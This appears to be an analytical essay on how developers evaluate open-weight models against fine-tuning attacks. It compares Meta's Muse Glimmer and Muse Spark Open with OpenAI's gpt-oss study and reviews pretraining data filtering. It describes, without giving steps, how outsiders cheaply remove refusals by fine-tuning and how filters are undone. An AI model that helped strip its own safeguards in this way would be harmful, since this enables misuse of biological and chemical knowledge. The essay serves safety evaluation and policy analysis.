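| Test (score in %) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| WMDP biology questions | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| WMDP chemistry questions | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Faults in laboratory procedures | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

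These scores are better evidence than a refusal rate. Models seldom refuse harmless science questions, so the scores are probably close to what the same models would get without refusals. They also show how quickly the problem has reached small models. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the largest Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, scored about 85% on the WMDP biology questions. Muse Glimmer does slightly better with less than a tenth of the parameters, although the two teams may have scored the test differently.

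Meta argues that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because larger open-weight models are more capable. Kimi K3 is more capable on every test, but few people can run it at home. Gemma and Qwen are the better comparison for someone with one good graphics card, and against them Muse Glimmer leads on two of the four tests above and comes second on the other two. Meta made that comparison too and called the models roughly equal, which seems fair.

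The card describes no tests of what Muse Glimmer could do after hostile fine-tuning, even though Meta offers a full-precision copy of the weights specifically for fine-tuning and research. Some of Meta's safety tests included extra filters on the user's input and the model's reply, which someone misusing the model would leave out. A full study like OpenAI's might have been excessive for a model so much weaker than Kimi K3, but it would have been reasonable to remove the refusals and repeat the tests, since outsiders have removed refusals from other models for a few dollars.

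Meta's general policy is better than this card suggests. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says that Meta typically assesses dangerous abilities on a version of the model without safety measures, considers how people might enhance those abilities, and promises to update its published report if it opens a previously closed model. Meta said in April 2026 that the same standards apply to open and closed releases. But the policy covers only frontier models, and Muse Glimmer fell outside it. Meta assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence".

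Testing a model before its safety training meets much of Lermen and colleagues' request, because fine-tuning returns a model to something like that state. Such testing doesn't show what an attacker could add by training the model for a particular task. In the second half of its procedure, Meta assesses how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place. This is sensible for a closed model, but the assessment of an open model should count only safeguards that survive after someone has downloaded and altered the weights.

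On 15 October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that it described as the most capable American open-weight model yet. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry risks of their own. The announcement also invites developers to fine-tune the model. The additional training may well reduce careless misuse, but studies since 2023 suggest that a determined person can undo it.

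Meta also says that the model met the thresholds its framework requires for release. It does not specify in the announcement whether the model met them before or after safety training, the most important detail for open weights. Meta pointed to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". A delay of a few weeks would be a minor lapse for a closed model, but open weights can't be recalled if a reader then finds a serious mistake in the report.

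OpenAI's study has not become a standard that all developers follow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models in Europe, the United States, China and Britain, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and that no standard is commonly adopted.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer that takes these tests seriously will sometimes get a bad result and need a better safeguard than refusals. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues knew of several ideas for making models harder to alter. One was a "self-destructing" model that would be hard to retrain for harmful purposes, but it was expensive to make and might not have worked for a general language model. Later defences of this kind have mostly failed when other researchers attacked them.

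Yang and colleagues had briefly suggested another approach, filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that an attacker has to teach the model the material instead of uncovering it.

The best-known result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained models without text on dual-use biology, and these models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The models did poorly on questions about biological threats but matched unfiltered models on general tests. The researchers also found that filtering works well combined with a safeguard added after pre-training.

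O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own defence, and developers of such defences have often overestimated them. But later research offers some support. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites 2026 studies, including one by Rathi and Radford, in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other safeguards.

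OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology, roughly halving several biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, to stop refusing, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. Halving the material evidently removed little of the ability, perhaps because a large model can learn the same facts from whatever remains. O'Brien and colleagues had more encouraging results, but they filtered more thoroughly and used much smaller models, so the two findings don't contradict each other. They do show that developers who say they filtered their data may have done very different things.

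Web access can also weaken a filter. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their altered model's gains in biology to its loss of refusals and use of a web browser. Another objection, from Lermen and colleagues, is that filtering doesn't help when the same ability has good and bad uses. Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. At least one alternative technique can produce two models from the same training, so a developer can reserve the more knowledgeable one for people it trusts.

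Developers of specialised biological models have filtered training data more readily. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. Researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. They could not say how much protection was left, because nobody knew how well the model would have performed without the filter.

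### Whether the research persuaded them

Wallace and colleagues cite some of the removal demonstrations. They argue that testing only the released version is a mistake because attackers may fine-tune it, and they cite Yang and colleagues first in support. They do not cite Lermen and colleagues or Gade and colleagues. Kang, one of the outside reviewers, co-authored the 2023 paper by Zhan and colleagues on removing GPT-4's refusals.

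However, OpenAI probably did not need outsiders to tell it that fine-tuning can remove refusals. To test its models, it makes versions that do not refuse, and it had recently done so for its ChatGPT agent. In the model card, OpenAI also presents the gpt-oss test as following from its "longstanding views on open model weights" and credits no outside research at that point. This is weak evidence, and weaker than the testing practice, because companies like to describe their policies as their own idea.

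The study's design suggests that OpenAI was mainly worried about capability. The dangers it chose to test and the High level both come from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In July 2025, weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. An open-weight model at that level would have been a much bigger problem than one that wrote rude messages. The EU's code of practice also mentions fine-tuning attacks, but it came out less than a month before the gpt-oss release, when testing was probably well under way. OpenAI may still have had the drafts in mind.

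Meta's reasons are less clear. Its framework says that "evolving regulatory requirements" and industry practice are among the things that might prompt it to publish an extra report. Meta organises its tests around catastrophic outcomes and the abilities that could lead to them, which again suggests concern about what newer models can do. That concern would give a company reason to test its models without safeguards even if nobody had published a removal demonstration.

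The papers most likely left developers unable to dispute in public that fine-tuning removes safety training, and may have made OpenAI's study somewhat more thorough. They also made it harder for a developer to offer a refusal rate as proof that open weights are safe. Meta's emphasis on extra safety training in October 2026 suggests that developers are still tempted to do this.
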